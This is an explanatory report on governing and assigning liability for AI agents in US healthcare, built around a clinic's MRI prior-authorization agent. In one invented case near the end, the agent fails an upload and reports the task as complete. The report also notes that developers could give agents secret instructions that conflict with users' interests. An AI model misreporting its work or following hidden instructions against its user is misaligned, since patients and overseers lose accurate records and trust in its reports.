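A silent trial shows whether the agent picks the right facts, but it can't reveal failed uploads because the agent submits nothing. The clinic can discover those only once the agent submits approved forms. When the agent begins to act alone, the clinic could limit it to requests where the form's code matches the signed order and every required document is attached.

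As in Utah's pilots, a trial that finds no errors can miss rare ones. Even if none of 500 forms has the wrong patient or knee, the true error rate could still produce as many as 37 bad forms a year at 25 forms each working day. A trial of 3,000 forms would give more assurance but would take about 24 weeks at that pace.

Reducing an agent's authority should be easier than expanding it. A supervisor could reduce it the same day, while expanding it would require the owner's signature and the required evidence. The clinic should set the triggers for a reduction before launch, because its staffing and budget may later depend on the agent's savings.

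### The AMA and the Joint Commission

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, published a governance framework on 13 October 2026 for agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". This is the reasoning behind staged permission. The framework isn't binding, and Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, describes it as part of industry groups' efforts to provide guidance while there is no federal regulation.

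The AMA's framework covers the agent's function, the evidence that it can perform that function, the consequences if it fails, what it may do and under what conditions, and who is responsible. The AMA wants providers to keep reassessing the evidence and the agent's authority. Providers must define the permitted actions and the oversight themselves, so two hospitals could follow the framework and give the same agent very different powers.

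The framework is also more open to independent agents than the policies the AMA's delegates adopted at their 2026 annual meeting. According to the AMA, those policies describe AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The two are compatible if agents earn authority only over narrow tasks, but they conflict if an agent can eventually earn the right to diagnose.

The Joint Commission (2026), which accredits most American health systems, launched a voluntary certification for whole organisations on 1 June. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, performance monitoring, and transparency and training. The commission developed it from guidance it released in 2025 after consulting more than 20 groups. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, has published its own governance playbooks, and its chief executive described the playbooks and the certification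 as "tightly aligned".

Certification adds an outside check that the AMA's questions lack, but it doesn't validate individual products. A hospital could have sound committees and training and still run an agent that often picks the wrong knee. The AMA's questions would make the hospital more likely to find that fault, though an agent that only fills in insurers' forms may not count as performing a clinical function. A hospital could use both, applying the certification's standards to the organisation and the AMA's questions to each agent.

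In July, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*). BENZAIT, a company that helped it prepare, told Biz New Orleans that the certification process took three weeks but the underlying framework had been in use for four years (*BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification*). The preparation included procedures for monitoring AI tools and reporting safety problems, and a separate review process for agentic AI.

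Abu Dhabi's health regulator published a framework in October that would require stronger evidence before an AI system could do a wider range of clinical work. Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) reports that later standards will define the evidence and thresholds for each stage.

### Signals that an agent is getting worse

An agent can get worse even if the clinic has not changed it, because the developer has updated the model or a payer has rewritten its criteria. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University recommended automated, recurring checks for this reason in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*. Ashish Atreja, a former hospital technology executive who now heads an AI company, said in the same article that most organisations had no way to monitor models continuously.

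Employees' corrections are usually the earliest sign that an agent is making errors. If employees keep changing the same field, the agent's instructions for that field are probably wrong. A sudden rise in rejected forms suggests a new fault.

Appeals take longer but can reveal errors that reviewers missed. When the clinic wins an appeal by sending a physiotherapy note that was already in the chart, its agent probably left the note out of the original request. A run of successful appeals against a payer's refusals under one rule suggests that the payer's software misapplies that rule.

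Agents and staff need different alarms for unusual access. An employee who opens charts at three in the morning may be snooping, but an agent that prepares the next day's requests does so every night. The clinic could set an alarm to go off if the MRI agent opens a chart with no pending imaging order, or starts reading 30 documents per request when it used to read three.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests pausing an authorization agent when a payer's approval rate differs significantly from its usual level. If the payer normally approves 20 of the clinic's 25 daily requests, a day with only 12 approvals is very unlikely to happen by chance. But if decisions take three days, the agent could send 75 faulty forms before the clinic sees the first results.

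Before accepting a new model, the clinic can run it on saved cases with known answers, but it needs enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the old model gets 5 percent of cases wrong and the new one 10 percent. On 50 cases, the clinic would expect two or three errors from the old model and five from the new one, a gap that chance could easily produce. On 400 cases, it would expect 20 and 40, and chance would be a much less likely explanation. The contract should require the developer to give notice of updates and keep the old version available during the test.

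These measures may miss harm that appears weeks later. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April proposed that hospital physicians meet regularly, for example weekly or monthly, to review every patient whose care involved AI recommendations, including any delayed consequences. These reviews could find problems that no alarm is set to detect, but in hospitals that use AI for most patients, physicians would have to review nearly everyone. Reviewing a sample of patients chosen by risk would be easier to sustain.

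### Stopping an agent in mid-task

According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a hospital has to decide before launch what makes the agent pause automatically, who may pause and restart it, how staff do the work while it is paused, and how often they test the stop. A sensible arrangement would let any employee on duty pause the agent but only its owner restart it, because an unnecessary pause loses a few hours of work while a premature restart could repeat the fault.

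Stopping an agent halfway through linked changes can be dangerous. Suppose a doctor has approved a switch from one blood thinner to another. If the agent has entered the new order but not cancelled the old one, a nurse may give both drugs. If it cancelled the old order first, the patient may get neither. FHIR offers a partial solution called a transaction, in which the server makes every change in a group or none of them. A transaction can't cover changes in both the clinic's EHR and a payer's portal, because those are separate systems.

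An orderly stop could go as follows:

1. Stop giving the agent new tasks, and hold any messages or orders it has scheduled for later.
2. Let a clinician finish or cancel any linked changes that would be dangerous half done.
3. Disable the agent's accounts and its access to the tool server. Cancelling a refresh token alone isn't enough, because an access token may keep working until it expires.
4. Check the EHR and the payer's portal for the last step that took effect in each open task.
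5. Assign every unfinished task to a named employee.

Staff should check the payer's portal because the connection may have failed just as the agent submitted the form. The agent's log would then show no reply, even if the payer received the form, and an employee who resent it without checking could create a duplicate request. But if an agent is sending records to the wrong insurers, staff should cut its access at once and deal with the half-finished work afterwards.

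The employees who take over need a list showing each patient, the last confirmed step, any deadline and the payer's reference number. They also need their own portal logins and enough time. If a form takes 20 minutes by hand, the agent's 25 daily requests would take more than eight hours, so the clinic has to decide in advance which patients come first.

Rehearsing a stop can show that it doesn't reach every component, or that nobody covers the fallback work at night. Before a restart, the agent should reread each chart. If a patient received a new diagnosis during the pause, a form prepared from the old chart would be wrong.

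### Repairing what the agent did

Correcting an agent's error starts with finding every action the same fault affected, which the audit trail should make possible. The remedy then depends on the type of action and who has already relied on it.

A hospital that finds a false diagnosis in a patient's summary should keep the original entry, because investigators may need to see what doctors read at the time. FHIR lets software mark many kinds of record as "entered in error" without losing the history. Copies in other doctors' charts need separate corrections. Under HIPAA, when a hospital accepts a patient's request for an amendment, it must make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, and others it knows hold the information and may rely on it to the patient's detriment. Any provider it informs that is covered by HIPAA must then amend its own record. The rule doesn't apply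 to consumer apps outside HIPAA. An amendment also can't undo decisions already made, such as keeping a woman off the contraceptive pill for a year because of a blood clot she never had.

The clinic can withdraw or replace an incorrect claim, usually by citing the payer's number for the original. If Medicare or Medicaid has already overpaid, the clinic must report and return the money, generally within 60 days of identifying the overpayment. It must also correct the patient's share of the bill. A refund won't necessarily undo the harm if the patient delayed other care because she thought she owed the money.

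**Denials.** A payer that discovers a faulty refusal can reverse it without waiting for an appeal. Suppose its software couldn't read one clinic's physiotherapy notes, so its physicians refused 400 requests for scans. If only 10 percent of those patients appeal, a payer that corrects only their cases leaves 360 refusals in place. It should reopen all 400 and tell the patients' doctors, since some patients will have paid for the scan themselves and others will now need different treatment. Reversing a refusal can't undo weeks of pain or a delay in treating a disease.

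Many prescribing systems can send the pharmacy an electronic cancellation, but if the drug is dangerous, staff should also phone because the pharmacy may already have dispensed it. If the patient has the drug at home, a clinician has to decide what the patient should do. An automatic message telling everyone to stop taking a drug could cause further harm. For example, stopping the blood thinner apixaban abruptly can raise the risk of a stroke.

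A message or disclosure also cannot be fully undone. Even if an insurer agrees to delete a psychiatric summary sent by mistake, its staff may remember what they read.

### Telling patients and reporting incidents

Patients need to know what happened, whether it could affect their health, what the clinic has corrected and what they should do. A clinician should phone when the danger is immediate, because a portal message can sit unread for days. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires care providers to tell patients about certain serious safety incidents and apologise. US federal law has no equivalent general duty, although some states and accreditation standards require disclosure of certain harmful outcomes.

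In the United States, the rules for reporting an agent's error to an outside body depend on what went wrong. The law has separate rules for privacy, medical devices and public money, and an error may fall under none of them.

| Incident | Who must hear of it | Duty under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's agent sends records to the wrong insurer | Affected patients and HHS; also the media if more than 500 residents of one state are affected | Yes, unless the clinic can show a low probability of compromise; patients must hear within 60 days of discovery |
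| A device may have contributed to a hospital patient's death or serious injury | The manufacturer; also the FDA after a death | Yes, within 10 working days, if the software legally counts as a device |
| Consumer health app discloses records without permission | Affected users and the FTC | Yes, if the Health Breach Notification Rule covers the company |
| Payer's software wrongly delays a scan | Nobody outside the payer | No general duty to report the individual error |
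| Clinic's agent names the wrong knee and staff correct the form | Nobody outside the clinic and payer | None |

Roughly half the states also require hospitals to report certain serious events, such as surgery on the wrong body part. Those duties usually depend on the outcome and apply whether or not software was involved. European and British data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

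Hospitals can report other errors voluntarily. Federal law protects the confidentiality of reports to patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse such cases. The Joint Commission's certification also calls for quality monitoring and "voluntary reporting of AI safety-related events", according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. Doctors want more than this, and in the AMA's 2026 survey they asked for monitoring of AI tools already in use, including adverse event reporting and audits, according to TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*.

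The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the FDA's guidance, the FTC's breach rules and similar measures don't amount to a coherent system. Gaps in incident reporting support that argument. If 40 clinics use the same agent and each sees two strange refusals, no clinic has much reason to suspect a common fault. The developer may be the only organisation that could see all 80 refusals. Until a regulator collects such reports, clinics can use their contracts to require the developer to investigate each report and warn its other customers.

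## Who is accountable when an agent causes harm

If an agent's mistake delays the scan of the woman with the locked knee by ten weeks and her injury gets worse, she may want an explanation, a penalty for whoever was at fault, and money for the larger operation and her lost wages. People use "accountability" for all three, but the organisation that can explain the mistake may not be the one that faces a penalty or pays.

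### Explaining, being penalised and paying

The clinic can usually best explain what happened, because it has the chart and should have the agent's log. The bodies that impose penalties have limited powers. A state medical board can discipline a doctor but not a software developer. HHS can fine a clinic for breaking HIPAA, but the fine goes to the government, and HIPAA gives patients no right to sue.

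Regulators can act without an injured patient, as CMS did when it imposed a corrective action plan on the WISeR contractor Virtix. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals chart-summarising software, over accuracy claims he considered misleading. The company denied wrongdoing.

To get compensation, a patient harmed by an AI agent generally has to prove who caused her injury, and courts have decided few comparable cases. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside healthcare. James Hennessy, a healthcare lawyer, said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) that there isn't yet enough case law to tell how courts will handle agents.

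### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for a principal under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can sue an agent that breaks those duties. Software can't agree to anything or pay damages. Under current law AI is property, so it has no duties and no direct liability, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which many courts consult, classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

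A deployer is usually bound by what its software does. Most American states have a law under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If a clinic's agent books a scanner slot and accepts a cancellation fee, the clinic probably owes the fee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws partly on Indian contract law, predicts that courts will reach the same result when a deployer has configured an agent, given it credentials and presented it to the public as acting on its behalf.

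An agent's promises can also bind its deployer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An American patient with an employer's health plan may have a weaker claim if her insurer's AI agent wrongly tells her that a scan is covered, because courts rarely let an informal statement change the plan's written terms.

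Replacing a clerk with an AI agent could make a clinic harder to sue for the same mistake. If a clerk carelessly types "left knee" and a patient is injured, the clinic is liable for her negligence even if it trained her well. That rule, called *respondeat superior*, depends on an employee having done something wrong. Software has no legal duty to be careful, so if an agent makes the same mistake, the patient may have to prove that the clinic itself was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising it.

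A court could avoid that result by treating the agent like an employee. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) also describes a proposed "non-delegable" duty, under which a hospital would remain responsible for safe care whether it gave the work to a person or a machine.

### The possible defendants

| Defendant | Legal route | What the patient must prove |
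|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Malpractice | Care below the professional standard caused her injury |
| Health system | Employer's liability | An employee's negligence at work caused it |
| Health system | Corporate negligence | The system's own carelessness in choosing, testing, staffing or supervising caused it |
| Payer | Breach of the insurance contract; bad faith under some policies | The payer broke a term, or refused without a reasonable basis |
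| Developer | Product liability | The software is a product, and a defect in it caused her injury |

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, defines the professional standard for clinicians as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide. Doctors who give standard treatment are usually not liable, whatever the software advised, but they usually are if they depart from it on bad advice. Jurors may be more lenient than legal doctrine would suggest. In an experiment with 2,000 people, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that most thought a doctor had acted reasonably in accepting an AI system's unusual recommendation, even though it injured the patient.

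The white paper describes surgeons as clearly responsible for the decisions they make. That fits a doctor who signs an order, but not a doctor whose clinic's agent submits a form while she is with another patient. The patient could accuse her only of poor supervision, and she would have a good defense if she had no say in the agent's settings.

**Health systems.** Many hospital doctors are contractors, but a hospital can still be liable for them if it presented them to patients as its own staff. With agents, corporate negligence is likely to matter more, because the health system sets the agent's limits and decides who checks its work. A patient could argue that a clinic was negligent because it skipped a silent trial or ignored a rise in staff corrections. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* similarly argues that a hospital can be directly liable under Romanian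 law if it lets AI decide without a doctor.

**Payers.** The amount a patient can recover from a payer depends on how she got her coverage. Suppose a payer wrongly refuses a $1,200 scan, and the delay costs the patient $40,000 in surgery and lost wages. If she bought her own policy, many states let her sue for bad faith and claim the $40,000. If she is covered through a private employer, a federal law called ERISA usually limits her to the $1,200 benefit and perhaps her legal fees.

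**Developers.** Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that patients can often win a product liability claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but that American courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only informs or advises. An agent that submits forms or books visits does more than advise, which should help a patient argue that it is a product. She would still need to show a defect, and many states require evidence of a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. For the MRI form, the safer design could be a check that the form's diagnosis code matches the one on the signed order.

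**Patients who send agents.** A patient's agent can weaken her legal claim if she is injured. Suppose it fills in an imaging centre's safety questionnaire and leaves out an old metal clip in her brain, which the MRI scanner's magnet could move. The centre's staff should ask her again in person, but they don't, and she is injured. If a jury puts her damages at $100,000 and her share of the fault at 30 percent, she would receive $70,000 in most states and nothing in the few where any fault defeats a claim. The law is unsettled on whether the agent's omission would count as hers, but it probably would if the law treats software as its user's instrument.

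She would also have trouble suing for disloyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a developer can give an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. A human agent who followed such instructions would breach the duty of loyalty, but software owes no such duty. A court or legislature would have to impose that duty on the company behind the software.

### Why agents make proof harder

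A patient may not know that software was involved. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, and only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients. Even a hospital may lack the evidence to explain a failure, because developers often hold the system logs and performance data, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS*.

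Next she has to show what careful use of an agent would have looked like. Expert witnesses can describe how competent surgeons operate, but they can't point to a settled practice among clinics for how many forms an agent may submit on its own. The AMA's framework and the Joint Commission's certification may help, since lawyers can cite voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care.

Causation is even harder to prove, because a rerun in which the agent works correctly doesn't show that it worked correctly the first time. Iong adds that if a system learns after it is sold, its developer can argue that the defect wasn't there at the time of sale.

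### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known American case about software and refused care is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients and their families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans from UnitedHealthcare. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, and the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

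nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of physicians' judgment and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. They also allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got far enough to reach a court. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days.

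The complaint's most quoted figure is that more than 90 percent of denials were reversed on appeal. That figure doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, according to the complaint.

UnitedHealth initially denied using nH Predict. It later argued that it hadn't used the tool before July 2019 and that the tool doesn't decide coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, said that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow CMS criteria and the plan's terms.

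The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed two of the seven claims to proceed. Patients normally have to finish Medicare's four-level appeals process before they sue, but Judge John Tunheim waived that requirement because the alleged tactics would have made appealing futile. He dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, and three under state statutes, because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on how these plans decide coverage.

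The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth's own policy documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on care. The court can compare that promise with what the company did without judging whether any refusal was medically right. Judge Tunheim did not decide whether the allegations were true, because judges must assume that they are at that stage.

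In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and how the company evaluated and disciplined the employees who recommended care. It did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the source code, data or rules. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. Because the company adopted both at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

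The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Because the plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their plans, UnitedHealth asked in August to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices filed with regulators. The plaintiffs opposed the request in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), mainly because it came more than a year after the deadline.

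nH Predict is a prediction tool, not an agent, so a person still has to stop the payments. An insurer whose agent sent the termination notice itself could hardly call the software a guide. The contract argument would carry over, since a promise that physicians decide is easier to break when software acts alone. But an insurer can rewrite its policy documents to mention automated tools, and a future patient would then lose the argument that saved this case. The order on disclosure may prove more lasting, because a deployer's staff targets and oversight records would be just as relevant in a case about an agent.

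### How vendor contracts shift the risk

Many vendor contracts require a physician's approval and broadly disclaim the vendor's liability, health lawyer Silverboard told Medical Economics (2026). They can also cap what a developer owes or include an indemnity, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. The patient hasn't signed the contract, so its cap doesn't bind her, but the contract can determine who ultimately pays.

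Suppose a jury awards a patient $500,000 and puts 60 percent of the fault on the clinic and 40 percent on the developer. In some states she can collect the full sum from the clinic, which could then normally recover $200,000 from the developer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees of $50,000, the clinic ends up paying $450,000. If the contract also requires a person to approve every form and the clinic let the agent submit forms alone, the developer might owe the clinic nothing.

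Mello and Guha recommend negotiating these agreements carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* says contracts should assign responsibility for updates, security, incident notices and access to logs, but notes that a contract can't cancel legal duties. A large hospital group can bargain for such terms, but a three-doctor practice usually has to accept the standard ones.

A sign-off clause may leave the reviewing clinician blamed for a system she can't control. She didn't choose the model or the daily quota, and experiments show that reviewers miss many errors even when they try to find them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Sara Gerke, a law professor, said in Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals now carry the burden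 of liability, and AJMC (2026) reports that physicians are often held responsible in malpractice cases involving AI.

There is still a case for holding reviewers responsible. Patients rely on a doctor's licence when she approves a treatment, and she has less reason to read the file if she has nothing to lose. Her employer or insurer usually pays the damages, but a payment made on her behalf is recorded in a national database that hospitals check before granting privileges. A fair rule would hold her responsible for errors she had the time and evidence to catch, and her employer responsible for the rest.

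### Who should pay

Many proposals begin by assigning liability to the deployer. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes one by the legal scholar Anat Lior, who would extend employers' liability for their employees to AI and make it strict, so that an injured person wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers and deployers could both count as principals and share the liability. Iong would keep clinicians responsible when AI only assists them and move liability to organisations as systems become more autonomous.

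If a clinic has to pay for every injury its agent causes, it has a reason to keep the agent away from tasks where errors are dangerous, even if it can't predict individual errors. *How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that blaming a human principal deters nothing when preventing the harm was impracticable. That is true of a single unforeseeable error, but the clinic also decides how much work to give the agent.

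The main argument for developer liability is that only the developer can fix the model. Suppose an update causes $5,000 of harm at each of 400 clinics. No clinic would spend much to investigate a loss that small, but a developer facing the whole $2 million would. But a developer can't see when a clinic has turned off approvals and given its agent a doctor's login.

*How to Count AIs* proposes placing capable agents inside limited-liability companies, so that an injured person could identify which agent acted and sue its company. This helps only if the company has money. Making the AI itself a legal person raises the same problem, and Iong notes that no jurisdiction has fully done so.

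A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose, and New Zealand compensates treatment injuries in general. A fund would help most where carelessness is hardest to prove. It would also create an odd distinction, since a patient injured by an agent would be paid but one injured by a clerk's identical mistake would have to sue. The fund would do little to make agents safer unless companies with worse records of harm had to contribute more.

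Compulsory insurance would ensure money is available once somebody is liable. Doctronic already carries malpractice cover voluntarily. Insurers could charge more for agents with poor records, but they don't yet have many years of claims to base prices on. They also face the risk that one bad update injures patients at hundreds of insured clinics at once.

*Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* proposes joint liability for clinicians and hospitals, with insurers or institutions paying the claims. A better rule for agents would make the deployer pay the patient first, require it to carry insurance, and let it recover the developer's share even if their contract caps the developer's liability. The patient can identify the clinic or health insurer she dealt with, and the deployer and developer have the records they need to dispute their shares. Deployers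 would pay more for insurance, and some small clinics might not use agents as a result.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive strengthens claims against developers. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the software runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

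An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts can consider its ability to learn after sale. A developer can remain liable for an update it controls, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. If a hospital substantially modifies an agent and the developer does not control the modification, the hospital can become liable as a manufacturer.

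The directive also addresses some problems of proof. Once a claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

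The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some loss of property or data. It could cover an overdose caused by an agent, but not a purely financial loss or the disclosure of a patient's records. Data protection law may give the patient a claim for the disclosure. National law still governs claims that a hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Neither directive covers claims under American law, and Great Britain keeps its older product liability rules.

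### Three versions of the MRI request

These invented cases are set in the United States.

The clinic lets its agent update charts from incoming letters without review. A letter from the physiotherapy practice names the left knee instead of the right, and the agent copies the error into the chart. The doctor relies on the chart when she signs the order for a scan, which shows a healthy left knee. Four months later, a surgeon finds a tear in the right knee. He could have repaired it earlier, but now he has to cut away the torn tissue.

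The clinic should explain the error and pay most of the damages, because it let software change charts with nobody checking. The doctor shares the fault, because she had examined the right knee but signed an order for the left. If she is an employee, the clinic also pays for her negligence, and a medical board could review her conduct. The physiotherapy practice bears a smaller share for its letter. The agent copied the letter accurately, so the developer should pay little unless it had promised a check against the rest of the chart.

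**A missed approval deadline.** The payer asks for the physiotherapy notes within 14 days. The agent tries to upload them after its portal session has expired, then reports the task as complete. The payer closes the request, and the scan takes place ten weeks late.

The clinic should have noticed that the request had gone unanswered, but the developer deserves a larger share of the responsibility than in the first case because it could have made the agent confirm the upload before reporting success. No licensed professional made the mistake, so a medical board has little to review. If the payer had missed its own deadline instead, the payer would be responsible, and a patient with a Medicare Advantage plan could have appealed as if the payer had denied the request.

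She may still receive no damages, because courts normally require a probability of more than one in two that the delay prevented her repair. Suppose 60 of 100 such patients could have a repair after a prompt scan, but only 40 after a ten-week delay. Of the 60 who can't have one after the delay, 40 couldn't have had one after a prompt scan either, and the other 20 could. The probability that the delay prevented her repair is therefore one in three. Some states allow partial damages for a lost chance.

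The clinic sends a complete request, but the payer's software misses the physiotherapy notes and recommends refusal. The payer's medical director approves 50 such refusals in a batch without opening any of the files.

The payer should be accountable in this case. It designed the queue, and it can't blame the software for a mistake that its physician's review was supposed to catch. The director is also at fault, though less so if the payer's quota left her no time to read. An insurance regulator can penalise the payer, and a medical board may be able to discipline the director. An Arizona appeals court held in 1997 that a medical board could discipline another insurer's medical director. The developer bears little of the blame unless it hid how often its software missed documents. If the woman is insured through a private employer, she will probably recover only the price of the scan.
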